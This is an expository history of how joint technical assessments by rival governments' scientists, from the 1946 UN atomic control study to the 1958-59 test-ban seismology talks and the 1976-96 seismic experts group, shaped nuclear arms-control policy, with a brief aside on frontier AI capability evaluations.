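# International technical assessments of contested dual-use technologies and their effect on policy

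## What a technical assessment can be asked to settle

A dual-use technology has legitimate civilian uses but can also be used to make weapons or cause other serious harm. Rival governments have asked their scientists to study such technologies together since at least 1946. That summer, advisers from twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in New York as the Scientific and Technical Committee of the UN Atomic Energy Commission to assess whether the world could have atomic energy without atomic weapons. They found no scientific reason why this would be impossible and adopted their report unanimously, but the negotiators who had requested it failed to reach a political agreement.

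The UN General Assembly created the UN Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946 and asked it for proposals to share basic science, confine atomic energy to peaceful use, rid national arsenals of atomic weapons and protect states that complied against those that cheated. The minutes in the Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946) show how early its members divided. In July Andrei Gromyko, for the Soviet Union, wanted a convention outlawing the bomb first, with any control authority to follow. Ferdinand Eberstadt, for the United States, wanted agreed controls first. When the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie proposed that bomb production stop during the talks, Eberstadt refused because his government thought a halt should result from the talks rather than precede them. The Australian chairman, H. V. Evatt, listed three matters in dispute: whether to outlaw the weapon on its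 own or only within a general plan, what controls such a plan would need, and how control would relate to the United Nations. Scientists could help with the controls but had little to offer on the other two matters.

On 31 July, Committee 2, the Commission's main negotiating group, asked the scientists "whether effective control of atomic energy is possible" and by what methods. A week later, it suspended its meetings to wait for the answer.

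The scientists met almost daily through August. They were drawn from delegations that included J. Robert Oppenheimer and Isidor Rabi for the United States, James Chadwick for Britain and D. V. Skobeltzyn for the Soviet Union. They agreed at the outset to leave politics to others, and they worked only from the pre-war literature and what governments had released since Hiroshima. On 26 September they adopted a cautiously worded conclusion that they did "not find any basis in the available scientific facts" for thinking effective control "not technologically feasible". They expressly left political feasibility aside and recommended no particular system, so they answered only half of what Committee 2 had asked. The Soviet member voted in favour, with the reservation that limited information made most of the conclusions "hypothetical and conditional".

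A week later The Spectator's *Towards Atomic Control* (1946) dropped that caution, and the double negative with it, telling British readers that the scientists had found control "technologically feasible". The article gave more weight to the signature of the Soviet scientist, Dr. Alexandrov, which it described as setting "the little toe of one Russian foot" on a very long ladder. In December the Commission itself went further, declaring in its general findings that control was feasible "scientifically, technologically, and practically". Those findings grew out of a text that the American representative, Bernard Baruch, submitted on 5 December. Gromyko forwarded the text to Moscow in *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov* (1946).

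The Soviet delegate took no part in discussing the draft. On 30 December the Commission adopted it by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining and the Security Council veto still in dispute, according to the New York Herald Tribune dispatch reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. In March 1947 Gromyko set out his objections, reported in the newspaper article *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*. He expected the control body to have a majority whose goodwill the Soviet Union could not count on, and he would not give the body's inspectors unlimited access to plants or let it decide the fate of the Soviet economy. When the UN Security Council took up the Commission's later reports in 1948, he recalled that serious difficulties had been plain a year earlier. Jacobson and Stein write in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (1966) that the control negotiations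 "foundered". In 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own nuclear device.

### The physics behind the dispute

Much of what the scientists wrote explained a few basic facts that later nuclear disputes also depend on. Natural uranium is nearly all uranium-238. About one part in 140 is uranium-235, the only material found in nature in useful quantity that can sustain a chain reaction. *Enrichment* raises the share of uranium-235. It is difficult because the two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions. According to figures reproduced by the UN Atomic Energy Commission, one wartime American enrichment plant cost $545 million and needed 25,000 construction workers at the peak. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to a few per cent, while bombs typically use around 90 per cent, and the same kind of plant can produce either. Enrichment is therefore *proliferation-sensitive*, meaning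 that its spread would bring more states or groups closer to a weapon.

*Plutonium* offers a second route. Inside a reactor, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239, which can fuel a reactor or a bomb. Plutonium is a different element from uranium, so extracting it chemically is easier than separating uranium isotopes. *Reprocessing* is the chemical separation of plutonium and uranium from used reactor fuel. A *breeder reactor* produces more nuclear fuel than it consumes, which greatly extends uranium supplies, but only if someone reprocesses the fuel and transports the plutonium.

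*Safeguards* are measures that detect or prevent the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. In 1946 the term covered everything from bookkeeping to international management of plants. It has since narrowed to accounting and inspection, mainly by the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957. *Verification* is the general term for using instruments, inspections or declarations to check whether parties keep an agreement.

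### Assessment, negotiation, inspection, regulation

A technical assessment is an organised study of what a technology can do, what risks it carries or how outsiders could monitor it. It does not bind anyone to a policy. Governments trade commitments in negotiations, and a government may accept every fact presented and still reject the deal. The Soviet Union came close to doing this in 1946, when its scientist voted for the technical report in September but its diplomat declined to vote for the plan in December.

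An inspection checks a particular place against an existing rule. The Commission defined it as "close and careful independent scrutiny of operations" to catch evasions, which requires a right of entry. An assessment can estimate whether inspectors would succeed, but it cannot grant them that right. A standing regulator has continuing legal powers to issue licences, set conditions and order a plant to close. The international agency that the Commission proposed, which was never created, would have both inspected and regulated, and would have run the most dangerous plants itself.

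The lack of binding force probably made the Soviet signature easier to get, since Moscow gave up little by signing. It also made the signature weak evidence of what Moscow would later accept.

### Possibility, risk and acceptance

People bring three kinds of question to an assessment, often without separating them.

One kind of question concerns what is physically possible, such as whether a country can make nuclear explosive from some common material instead of uranium. Measurement and theory can settle such a question, at least in principle, and the answer is the same for every country. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, an American government study of March 1946, concluded that uranium was indispensable for production on any scale that mattered to security, and noted that protection would be much harder if clay or iron could be used instead.

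Questions about the likelihood or size of a risk have less definite answers. The 1946 committee had to consider whether someone had made a secret discovery that would invalidate its analysis. Its members could not rule this out logically, but they judged it improbable on scientific grounds. This was a sensible estimate rather than a measurement. Many such estimates also depend on guesses about people, such as whether a government would try to hide a refinery and how well it could do so. Competent experts can disagree on these questions without either side having made a mistake.

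How much risk is acceptable, and in exchange for what, is a matter of values. The answer depends on what a country stands to lose and whom it trusts. A physicist can give valuable help by explaining the consequences of each choice, but has no special authority to decide between them.

Committee 2 had to judge whether effective control was possible. The word "effective" made the answer depend on how much risk was acceptable as well as on what was technically possible. The negotiators did not specify how much plutonium could go missing, or how long the loss could go unnoticed, before control became ineffective. The scientists may have used a double negative in their answer to avoid inventing a figure.

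The UN Atomic Energy Commission's second study, on safeguards, was less careful, and it shows how a judgement about acceptable risk can be mistaken for a finding about physical possibility. To detect theft from an enrichment plant, an accountant calculates a *material balance*, which is the uranium that went in minus what came out and what is still inside. Measurement errors can hide a theft. In a hypothetical plant that handles 10,000 kilograms a year with an error of one per cent, the balance could not rule out the loss of 100 kilograms. The Commission reported that nobody could yet rely on this method, which is a fair technical finding. It added that even a greatly improved balance would leave so much inherent danger that the international agency would have to manage the plant. For most plants that extract plutonium, it found that adequate safeguards were "only possible" under such management.

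No measurement could overturn that claim about enrichment plants, because the claim already allows for better measurements. It rests on a judgement that the remaining danger is intolerable and that governments should give up control of their plants to remove it. That judgement may well have been right. But a government that expected to be outvoted on the agency had reason to weigh the matter differently, and the wording made its refusal look like a disagreement about physics. Both sides presented judgements as technical findings, and not only in that year. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* describes American and Soviet experts in 1959 reading the same seismic data along national lines.

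The same distinctions apply to artificial intelligence. *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so the systems it refers to change from year to year. A *capability evaluation* tests what an AI system can do under stated conditions of access, tools and effort. It addresses possibility: a success shows that the system can do the task, but a failure does not show that it can't, because a tester with better tools might succeed. *Misuse uplift* is the increase in a person's ability to cause harm from using an AI system, compared with using the resources they would otherwise have, such as a search engine or a textbook. Testers can estimate it by giving similar people the same task with and without the system. The size of a risk depends on uplift, but also on how many people would attempt the harm, which no test of the system measures. How much uplift a society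 should tolerate for the sake of a system's benefits is a question of acceptance.

### A ladder of policy effect

A policy effect is a change in a government's position, decision or institutions that would probably not have happened without the assessment. There is dispute over why some findings have policy effects and others do not. Comparing cases requires a scale, and the one below has five levels. The lowest two are not policy effects in the strict sense, but they are the easiest to document and so the easiest to mistake for policy effects.

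| Rung | What it takes | The 1946 scientific report | What might have happened anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received | The intended readers take delivery and discuss it | Committee 2 took it up on 2 October | Delegates could have found most of the facts in print |
| Cited | Officials rely on it in public | The Commission copied its conclusions into its own findings | The American delegation would probably have claimed feasibility regardless |
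| Changes a position | A government abandons a view it held before | No clear case; Soviet objections to the control plan continued | A government may have been moving already |
| Changes a decision | Someone with authority acts differently | Committee 2 studied safeguards plant by plant, in the scientists' order; no known change in a national decision | Any serious study of safeguards might have followed the same order |
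| Creates an institution | A lasting body or programme comes into being | None | Governments may have planned the body before the study began |

Each entry in the last column is a judgement about what would have happened without the assessment. Even receipt, which seems easy to document, means little if the readers would have learned the same things elsewhere. The 1946 scientists used no secret information, so they mainly added their joint signature. Citation is even less reliable evidence, because officials like to quote experts to support decisions they have already made.

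Two kinds of evidence make the judgement less arbitrary: a record of the government's position before the study began, and a detail in the later decision that only the study supplied. Committee 2's resolution of 8 October contains such a detail. It ordered work on safeguards against the particular misuses that the scientists had identified, so the report's influence on the Commission's own programme is fairly certain. Timing alone is poor evidence. The Spectator took Alexandrov's signature as the first sign that Soviet policy might be changing, but within three months the Soviet delegate was taking no part in the discussion of the Commission's report.

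Two opposing biases affect estimates of how much an assessment influenced policy. Governments are more likely to commission a joint study when they already half want an agreement, so a treaty that follows a study tends to make the study look more influential than it was. An assessment that leads a government to drop a bad idea may leave no treaty, no new body and few documents, so its influence is easy to underestimate.

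## Experts from rival governments: the nuclear test detection talks of 1958 and 1959

In 1958 the nuclear powers again asked their scientists for advice, this time on a narrower question than in 1946: whether a network of instruments could detect secret nuclear tests. Experts from eight countries answered that it could, within stated limits, and ten weeks later diplomats opened negotiations for a test ban. By the end of 1959 American and Soviet scientists were drawing opposite conclusions from the same seismic records. The treaty their governments signed in 1963 did not cover the underground explosions they had argued about.

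### Why Eisenhower wanted experts first

A halt to nuclear testing looked like a small step that might get around the deadlock, which had lasted since 1946, over whether controls or a ban should come first. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, a history of the early talks on a comprehensive test ban treaty, trace the public demand for a halt to radioactive fallout. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and killed one man. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the West did too. It had finished an intense series of tests days earlier, and the United States was about to begin its own.

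President Eisenhower replied by proposing that technical experts meet to study how to police a ban. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, refused on 22 April, arguing that experts could contribute nothing until governments had agreed and that studying controls would only cause delay. Eisenhower tried again six days later, calling such studies "necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". The phrase suited both sides because it was ambiguous. Moscow took it to mean that the experts would settle the details of a treaty that was already coming, while Washington took it to mean that they would find out whether a treaty was possible. Khrushchev accepted on 9 May.

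His acceptance caught the Americans unprepared. Jacobson and Stein found that Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had apparently drafted the first invitation himself and thought the Soviets were extremely unlikely to accept. The State Department sent the second without consulting the Defense Department or the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency in charge of American nuclear weapons. Both opposed a ban.

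Eisenhower's order of business made sense if ignorance about detection was the obstacle. But it also required governments to know what they would do with the answer, and here Khrushchev had a point. Any network has a *detection threshold*, the smallest explosion it can reliably detect, and a higher threshold for telling an explosion from an earthquake. Lowering either one takes more or better stations. How large an undetected explosion the United States could accept was a military and political judgement. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe had studied the problem early in 1958, but the National Security Council spent about forty-five minutes on its report, five of them on detection. Several scientists urged the Administration to settle on a figure, but it left the matter to its delegation in Geneva.

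### Eight countries in Geneva

The Conference of Experts met for 30 sessions between 1 July and 21 August 1958. Scientists from the United States, Britain, France and Canada made up one side, and scientists from the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania made up the other. Scoville, an adviser to the American delegation, writes in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* that the smaller Eastern delegations only presented papers that the Soviet side had apparently written.

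Dulles told reporters that he foresaw no need to give the American experts political guidance, but the US government considered their politics when choosing the three members. Barth describes Ernest Lawrence as an opponent of a test ban, Robert Bacher as a moderate supporter, and the chairman, James Fisk of Bell Telephone Laboratories, as neutral. The chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission had wanted Edward Teller, the best-known scientific opponent of a ban, and proposed Lawrence when others resisted. Eisenhower's science adviser recommended Bacher and Fisk. Jacobson and Stein interpret this balance as an admission that the work would require judgements that personal views could influence. The Soviet government included a senior diplomat, Semen Tsarapkin, who never spoke in the formal sessions but clearly had much influence on the Soviet position. The Americans brought three junior diplomats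 as advisers.

The experts had relatively little trouble with explosions in the air or at sea, because these produce pressure waves, radio signals or radioactive debris. In one early exchange, Soviet scientists presented theoretical estimates of how far away instruments could pick up the sound of an explosion in the air. Three Western scientists spent a night going through more than 200 observations of real tests and found that the practical ranges were much shorter. Scoville records that the Soviet side argued for a while and then accepted the Western text with minor changes.

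Deep underground explosions are harder to monitor, because the only signal that reaches distant observers is a seismic wave, and earthquakes make those too. *Detecting* an event means noticing that it happened, and *identifying* it means deciding whether it was an earthquake or a bomb. To identify events, the experts relied on the direction in which the ground first moves. An explosion pushes rock outwards on every side, so the first wave should lift the ground at every station. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so the ground should drop at some stations, and one clear drop would rule out a bomb.

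In practice the first movement is often tiny. The experts also had data from only one contained underground nuclear explosion, Rainier, which the United States had fired in Nevada in September 1957. Its *yield*, or explosive energy, was 1.7 kilotons (a kiloton equals 1,000 tons of TNT). A station in Alaska had recorded it from 3,700 kilometres away, but Richards and Zavales point out that the same day's trace contains many signals of similar size. The Soviet experts thought theory and data from TNT explosions could fill the gap. The Americans replied that the Rainier readings were too inconsistent to extrapolate from.

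### Three networks

Each of the three main participants produced a design for a worldwide network of control posts.

| Design | Number of posts | How the designers arrived at it | Expected performance underground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet proposal | 100 to 110 | Spacing that suits the acoustic detection of explosions in the air, with existing earthquake stations as a supplement | Meant to work at one kiloton; Western experts thought it far too sparse |
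| American study | About 650 | A readable first movement at five stations for each event | Identifies 90 per cent of events equivalent to one kiloton or more |
| British compromise | 160 to 170 on land, plus ten ships | An array of about ten seismographs at each land post | Identifies 90 per cent of events equivalent to five kilotons or more, and few at one kiloton |

The conference recommended a system based on the British design. The number of posts fell from 650 to 170 mostly because the target changed from one kiloton to five, where the same criterion of five readable stations is much easier to meet. Scoville says that the Western delegation suggested the change and that the Soviet experts, who had pressed for one kiloton, went along. The Soviet design for five kilotons needed only 130 posts, but the Soviet experts accepted the Western figure just before the conference ended. By choosing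 five kilotons, the scientists decided how large a secret explosion the world could risk missing, a question that Washington had declined to answer.

The experts expected the network to have a good chance of detecting explosions down to one kiloton anywhere except underground. They acknowledged that it would detect a one-kiloton underground explosion but could seldom tell it from an earthquake. Even among earthquakes as strong as explosions of five kilotons or more, 20 a year by the Soviet estimate and 100 by the American would remain unidentified.

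Inspectors would have to visit the sites of those events, because only radioactive debris could prove that a bomb had gone off. After Rainier, investigators who knew where to look took more than two months to find radioactive material. An inspection team would have to search 40 to 80 square miles. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* (1958) noted that such an area could include all of San Francisco. The Soviet delegation accepted inspection in principle, which Scoville considered its most important concession, but the experts did not agree on who could order a visit. The West wanted one for every suspicious event that remained unidentified, while the Soviet Union wanted a control commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member state.

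The experts concluded that "a workable and effective control system" was "technically feasible", given the capabilities and limitations they listed. The word "effective" had caused trouble in 1946. The experts now attached figures to it, but they could not say whether a system that left 20 to 100 events a year unexplained was good enough.

Even so, the report changed policy. On 22 August, a day after the conference closed, Eisenhower offered to negotiate a treaty based on the experts' findings and to suspend American tests for a year from the start of the talks, provided that the Soviet Union did not test either. The State Department wanted the suspension largely to satisfy public opinion, which would have pressed for it even without the report. But Eisenhower named the experts' control system as the starting point of his offer, and the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission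 could have resisted the offer much more easily if the experts had failed to agree.

### New data and a new way to cheat

In October 1958, before the suspension took effect, the United States carried out a series of 37 tests, Hardtack II. Several were underground, and two of them, Logan at 5 kilotons and Blanca at about 20, produced seismic data good enough to check the experts' estimates. On 5 January 1959 American diplomats told their Soviet counterparts that the data did not support those estimates.

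The problem was *seismic magnitude*, a logarithmic measure of an event's size. Each unit of magnitude represents a tenfold difference in the size of the waves, corrected for distance. American seismologists now believed they had overestimated Rainier's magnitude because the seven best stations nearby had given unusually large readings, and they lowered it from 4.25 to 4.06. Small earthquakes are much more common than large ones, so if a bomb of a given yield makes a smaller signal than expected, more earthquakes resemble it. The Americans also found that the first movement had to be three times as large as the background noise, rather than twice as large, for its direction to be readable. Together these changes raised the yield at which the network could identify 90 per cent of events, from 5 kilotons to about 20.

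Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that between 700 and 3,000 earthquakes a year would resemble a five-kiloton explosion, rather than the 20 to 100 estimated earlier. This very large increase rested on only two useful explosions and a revised reading of a third, Rainier. Richards and Zavales put the margin of error on Rainier's magnitude at 0.4 either way, about twice the size of the correction.

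At almost the same time, scientists at the RAND Corporation, an American defence research institute, worked out how to muffle an underground blast. A bomb that explodes in tightly packed rock crushes and permanently deforms its surroundings, sending out strong seismic waves. In a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls stays low enough for the rock to flex and spring back, so far less energy goes into those waves. Specialists call this *decoupling*. Albert Latter and his colleagues calculated that it could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300. With that reduction, a bomb 20 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima could produce the same signal as a one-kiloton explosion.

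Critics such as Teller had already complained that the 1958 conference ignored deliberate evasion. The omission was odd, because the US Senate had asked seismologists about it before the conference opened. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, several of them suggested wiring a bomb's trigger to a seismograph so that the bomb would explode during a large earthquake.

An American panel led by Lloyd Berkner reviewed both problems and considered neither hopeless. In March 1959 it advised that fitting each post with 100 seismometers instead of 10 would make the first movement much easier to read, and that a cavity would probably reduce the apparent yield about tenfold. But Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider the new data. Eisenhower proposed a ban covering only the atmosphere and the oceans instead, and Khrushchev rejected it. In November the Soviet Union agreed to let its seismologists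 discuss the data.

### Technical Working Group 2

American, Soviet and British scientists met in Geneva in November and December 1959 as Technical Working Group 2, and began by arguing over their task. The US government had instructed its delegation to update the estimates of what the network could detect, look for improvements, and find criteria for telling earthquakes from explosions and for deciding when to send inspectors. The Soviet chairman, the geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov, wanted to keep the 1958 report intact as the basis for a treaty. Barth, who read the verbatim records, shows that Fedorov treated that report almost as a legal text and dismissed the new American results as mere "views".

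The delegations quarrelled at length over the Benioff seismograph, the standard American instrument, which had recorded the Hardtack II explosions. The Soviet scientists objected that it did not match the 1958 specifications, so its readings could not count against the 1958 network. Fisk answered that no existing instrument matched them, including the Soviet ones. In the second week the delegations discovered that the confusion arose partly because the English and Russian versions of the 1958 report differed, and each side had taken the specifications to describe the kind of instrument it already used.

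The Americans then had a seismograph built to the Soviet reading of the text and set it up in Oklahoma on 9 December beside one like those used for Hardtack II. A small earthquake occurred within eight hours. According to Jacobson and Stein, the instrument built to the Soviet reading was considerably worse at showing the first movement. The Soviet scientists continued to say that the Hardtack II data were irrelevant. They had objected that the American instruments did not conform to an agreed text, and comparing the instruments' performance could not resolve that objection.

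The argument about which readings to use had more scientific substance. Waves from a shallow event fade with distance, almost vanish in a *shadow zone* that begins about 1,000 kilometres away, and grow stronger again beyond about 2,000. A layer deep in the Earth's mantle causes this by spreading the waves out. Readings from inside the zone therefore lower the average magnitude. The Soviet seismologist Yurii Riznichenko left them out, along with much lower readings from two Californian stations. For Blanca, his method gave an average of 5.1 and the American one 4.8. Romney insisted that all valid data be included, and the mathematician John Tukey told Riznichenko that most statisticians would look at his procedure "in a very peculiar way". Leaving out readings with a known bias can be proper, but nobody had agreed on a rule for doing so before seeing whether the exclusions would raise or lower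 the average.

Bethe, who favoured a test ban, and Latter, who opposed one, presented the cavity theory together. Bethe later wrote that he had felt "deeply embarrassed" to suggest that the Russians might cheat on such a scale. Soviet scientists first replied that a cavity would make no difference, or might even strengthen the signal. Jacobson and Stein report that the Soviet scientists accepted the theory after private meetings and disputed only whether it could work in practice. Barth finds no such agreement in the formal record, where the Soviet scientists dismissed the theory as speculation. Britain had tested the idea with small TNT charges, and the results tended to support Latter.

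The delegations also failed to agree on what should trigger an inspection. The Soviet side wanted to inspect only events that showed positive signs of being an explosion, but the Western scientists said seismic data contained no such signs. The group recorded some agreed improvements to the network in one annex and set out the Soviet, British and American views in three others.

### From a line on a graph to thousands of earthquakes

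In their quarrel over data, the two sides disagreed about what magnitude a bomb of a given yield produces. Both plotted magnitude, M, against yield in kilotons, Y, for five American underground tests and looked for the line that fitted best. The Americans proposed M = 3.65 + log Y. The Soviet scientists excluded data from the smaller explosions, recalculated some of the magnitudes and proposed M = 4.2 + 2/3 log Y. The logarithms are to base 10, so at 5 kilotons, where log Y is about 0.70, the American line gives a magnitude of about 4.35 and the Soviet line about 4.67.

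| Yield | American line | Soviet line | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 3.65 | 4.20 | 0.55 |
| 5 kilotons | 4.35 | 4.67 | 0.32 |
| 20 kilotons | 4.95 | 5.07 | 0.12 |

As a rule of thumb, earthquakes become about ten times as numerous with each unit decrease in magnitude, so a gap of 0.55 changes their number by a factor of about 3.5 (10^0.55). The American seismologists estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year were at least as strong as a one-kiloton explosion. Using the Soviet magnitude for the explosion, with nothing else changed, lowers that figure to about 7,000. Barth reports that the first Soviet estimate was 7,400, so the choice of line is enough to explain nearly all of the difference between the two delegations at that point.

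It does not explain the final Soviet figure of 3,000. The Soviet scientists must have changed something else, such as the number of earthquakes they expected at a given magnitude. The Americans multiplied the 1958 conference's agreed estimate of 10,000 by two and a half, while the Soviet side cut it by more than two thirds.

The two lines differ most at one kiloton, where the evidence was weakest. At 20 kilotons, the choice between them changes the number of earthquakes by only about a quarter. Either line would have been adequate for a treaty that banned only large underground explosions, but a complete ban had to cover small ones too.

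### Thin science or national policy?

One explanation for the split is that seismologists did not know enough. Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist on the American delegation, told Congress in April 1960 that good records of small earthquakes existed only for California and New Zealand. He said that applying them to the Soviet Union introduced uncertainties "considerably larger" than the change Hardtack II had caused, and he thought the United States had probably made too much of the issue. Fewer than thirty of the stations that recorded Logan and Blanca had instruments calibrated well enough to measure magnitude. Three magnitude scales were in use, and nobody knew exactly how to convert one into another.

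But if uncertainty caused the disputes, scientists should have disagreed within delegations as well as between them. In the records that Barth studied, no Soviet scientist defended the Benioff seismograph and no American attacked it, and the other disputes split the same way. This favours the second explanation, that each side read the evidence to suit its government. The Soviet government wanted a complete ban soon, with few foreigners on its soil, and its scientists found that detection was easy. American scientists, whose government distrusted the Soviets, found that it was hard.

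Both delegations may have been honest. Barth found nothing in the official records to show that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, and the Americans were not instructed to disagree. Jacobson and Stein infer from the Soviet delegation's behaviour that it could not accept any finding that implied more control posts or inspections. They think the Americans were also working within political limits, though perhaps self-imposed ones. Fisk said that his side had felt obliged to be "as careful and as conservative as we could". Caution would lead scientists to report the worst plausible figure if they expected the other side to cheat, or the best if they expected it to exploit every doubt.

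The two explanations are compatible. Thin data left a wide range of defensible answers, and policy influenced which end of the range each delegation chose. Bethe's defence of the cavity theory shows that a scientist could argue against his own political hopes when he found the physics convincing. The 200 acoustic observations of 1958 show that good data could change the Soviet position when the Soviet side wanted an agreement. The Oklahoma trial is harder to explain this way, because its direct evidence changed nothing. By December 1959 more data would have helped only if both governments had been willing to revise the 1958 figures.

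### What later measurements showed

The Americans had overestimated the number of earthquakes in the Soviet Union, basing their figures on records for 1932 and 1936. In 1962, with better data, they cut their estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.0 from about 600 a year to 170. Richards and Zavales judge that Romney's 1959 testimony was very inaccurate. He had expected 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China that nobody could distinguish from a five-kiloton explosion, but by the early 1970s the number had turned out to be roughly zero.

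The two lines were closer to each other in accuracy. By 1981 seismologists had arrived at M = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y for the Nevada site, which gives 3.92 at one kiloton and 4.49 at five. Both values fall between the rival values of 1959. Neither delegation had allowed for how much the magnitude produced by an explosion of a given size depends on local geology. At the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, a one-kiloton explosion produced a magnitude of about 4.45, higher than even the value on the Soviet line, so an explosion there was easier to detect than one of the same size in Nevada.

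The first movement of the ground proved very unreliable, as the Americans had feared. Estimates of an event's location could also be wrong. Seismologists placed Gnome, a three-kiloton explosion in New Mexico in December 1961, about 130 kilometres underground, when its true depth was about 350 metres. Under criteria that the Soviet Union had proposed, an event at the estimated depth would have counted as an earthquake and escaped inspection.

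A different method later allowed seismologists to tell explosions from earthquakes. They compared the waves that travel through the Earth's interior with those that spread along its surface, and found that explosions produce much weaker surface waves than earthquakes whose interior waves are the same size. James Brune and colleagues published early results in 1963, too late to affect the treaty. The method needed good records from around the world, which came from a network of about 125 standardised stations that the United States built on the Berkner panel's advice. American government funding for seismology grew more than thirtyfold in the early 1960s, which may be the most lasting policy effect of the failed talks. Governments resumed joint seismic work in 1976.

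Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, without the network that the experts had recommended. They estimate that the network, if governments had built it, would have performed about ten times better than the level then thought necessary. This judgement relies on hindsight, since nobody at the 1959 talks had the surface-wave method. But it means that the experts of 1958 had reached a sounder conclusion than their critics believed, even though the first-movement method they relied on was poor.

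The cavity theory also held up in part. In December 1966, in an experiment called Sterling, American scientists exploded a 0.38-kiloton nuclear device in a salt cavity in Mississippi and found that the cavity weakened the seismic signal by a factor of about 70. That is a serious loophole, though well short of the factor of 300 that Latter had calculated. An earlier nuclear explosion of 5.3 kilotons had created the cavity, and a cheat would have had to hide that explosion as well. Digging a cavity was no easier. In 1962 American engineers planned one for a 100-ton explosion at a cost of $3.2 million, and by 1965 they had spent more than that without starting construction. A determined government could probably have muffled a small test, but the theory was much less of a threat to a ban than it had seemed in Geneva.

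### The treaty that left underground tests out

After 1959, diplomats tried to reach a compromise despite the disagreement. In February 1960 the United States proposed limiting the ban on underground tests to those above magnitude 4.75, which its experts equated with about 20 kilotons, and allowing about twenty inspections a year in the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union accepted the threshold on condition that both sides also temporarily refrained from smaller tests, but refused a fixed number of inspections. It resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States soon followed. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both governments, President Kennedy asked for eight to ten inspections a year and Khrushchev offered two or three.

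Seismology could not determine how many inspections were right. Jacobson and Stein record that many of the American scientists in Technical Working Group 2 had already come to agree with the Soviet position that the number was essentially political. The United States saw each inspection as a deterrent, while the Soviet Union saw it as an opportunity for espionage.

In July 1963 Khrushchev dropped his demand that any partial treaty include a halt to underground tests, and negotiators in Moscow finished the Limited Test Ban Treaty in ten days. It banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It required no control posts or inspectors, because each side could watch for such explosions with its own instruments. Doubts about seismology were a major reason the treaty left out underground tests, but better science might not have been enough to change that. Kennedy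 lacked the votes in the Senate for a complete ban, and the American Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the limited treaty only on condition that extensive underground testing continued. Over the next three decades six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground nuclear tests, about one a week.

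## Joint experiments: the seismic monitoring group of 1976 to 1996

In 1976 seismologists from both Cold War blocs began designing a worldwide network to monitor underground nuclear tests, although there was no prospect yet of a treaty that would use it. The Group of Scientific Experts, as they were called, met in Geneva for twenty years and tried out successive versions of the network in three worldwide trials. Much of their design went into the monitoring system of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The treaty has never entered into force, but the system has been running for more than two decades.

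### A Swedish proposal with a narrow mandate

By the early 1970s scientists had plenty of chances to talk about detection. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), a history of the Group by an Italian member, mentions a 1969 study by seismologists from ten countries, four of them nuclear powers. In July 1973 experts met at the Geneva disarmament conference, and five governments submitted papers. Two researchers from Sweden's defence research establishment, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, left convinced that occasional meetings would achieve nothing. They wanted a standing group with a mandate from governments and the same agenda at each session.

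Sweden proposed the Group in March 1976, and the conference set it up on 22 July. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2019) describes the proposal as an attempt to make partial progress while the superpowers disagreed about whether anyone could verify a ban.

The experts' mandate was to specify a system of existing and planned seismic stations, links to carry their data and centres to process it, along with its costs. The mandate did not cover whether governments should ban nuclear tests, or whether the system would be good enough to police a ban. It also did not cover inspections, which the experts of 1959 had argued about.

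Scientists from 21 member states of the conference and six invited countries attended at least one of the first four sessions. Soviet scientists missed the first, in August 1976, but joined within a year. China was taking part by 1986. Ulf Ericsson of Sweden chaired the Group until his death in 1982, and Dahlman then led it until it ended. Frode Ringdal of Norway, the scientific secretary from the first meeting, was still taking part in the last meeting.

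The Group adopted its reports by consensus, but it kept national differences from blocking them by putting national findings in appendices that needed nobody else's consent. The Conference on Disarmament's *Quatrième rapport à la Conférence du désarmement du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques* (1986) has seven such appendices. Political disagreements still arose occasionally. In March 1986 some delegations wanted to tie the Group's future work to progress on a test-ban treaty, while others said that such matters lay outside its technical responsibilities. The Conference on Disarmament (1986) recorded both views in three short paragraphs, and the Group then scheduled its next session.

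### Three worldwide tests

The Group named its trials GSETT, for Group of Scientific Experts' Technical Test.

| Test | Main period | Participation | What the stations supplied | Data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSETT-1 | 15 October to 14 December 1984 | 75 stations in 37 countries | Measurements read from seismograms | Moscow, Stockholm, Washington |
| GSETT-2 | 22 April to 9 June 1991 | 60 stations, 34 countries | Measurements and recorded waveforms | Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm, Washington |
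| GSETT-3 | From 1 January 1995 | 43 primary and 90 auxiliary stations by August 1996; 60 countries contributed in some way | Continuous waveforms from primary stations, extracts on request from auxiliary ones | Arlington, Virginia |

In 1984 most stations still recorded on paper. An analyst read off when each wave arrived, how large it was and how long each oscillation lasted. The Group called these figures Level I data. Each country's weather service forwarded them to the data centres over the World Meteorological Organization's telecommunication network. The centres compared arrival times from different stations, worked out where and when each event had happened, and sent bulletins back.

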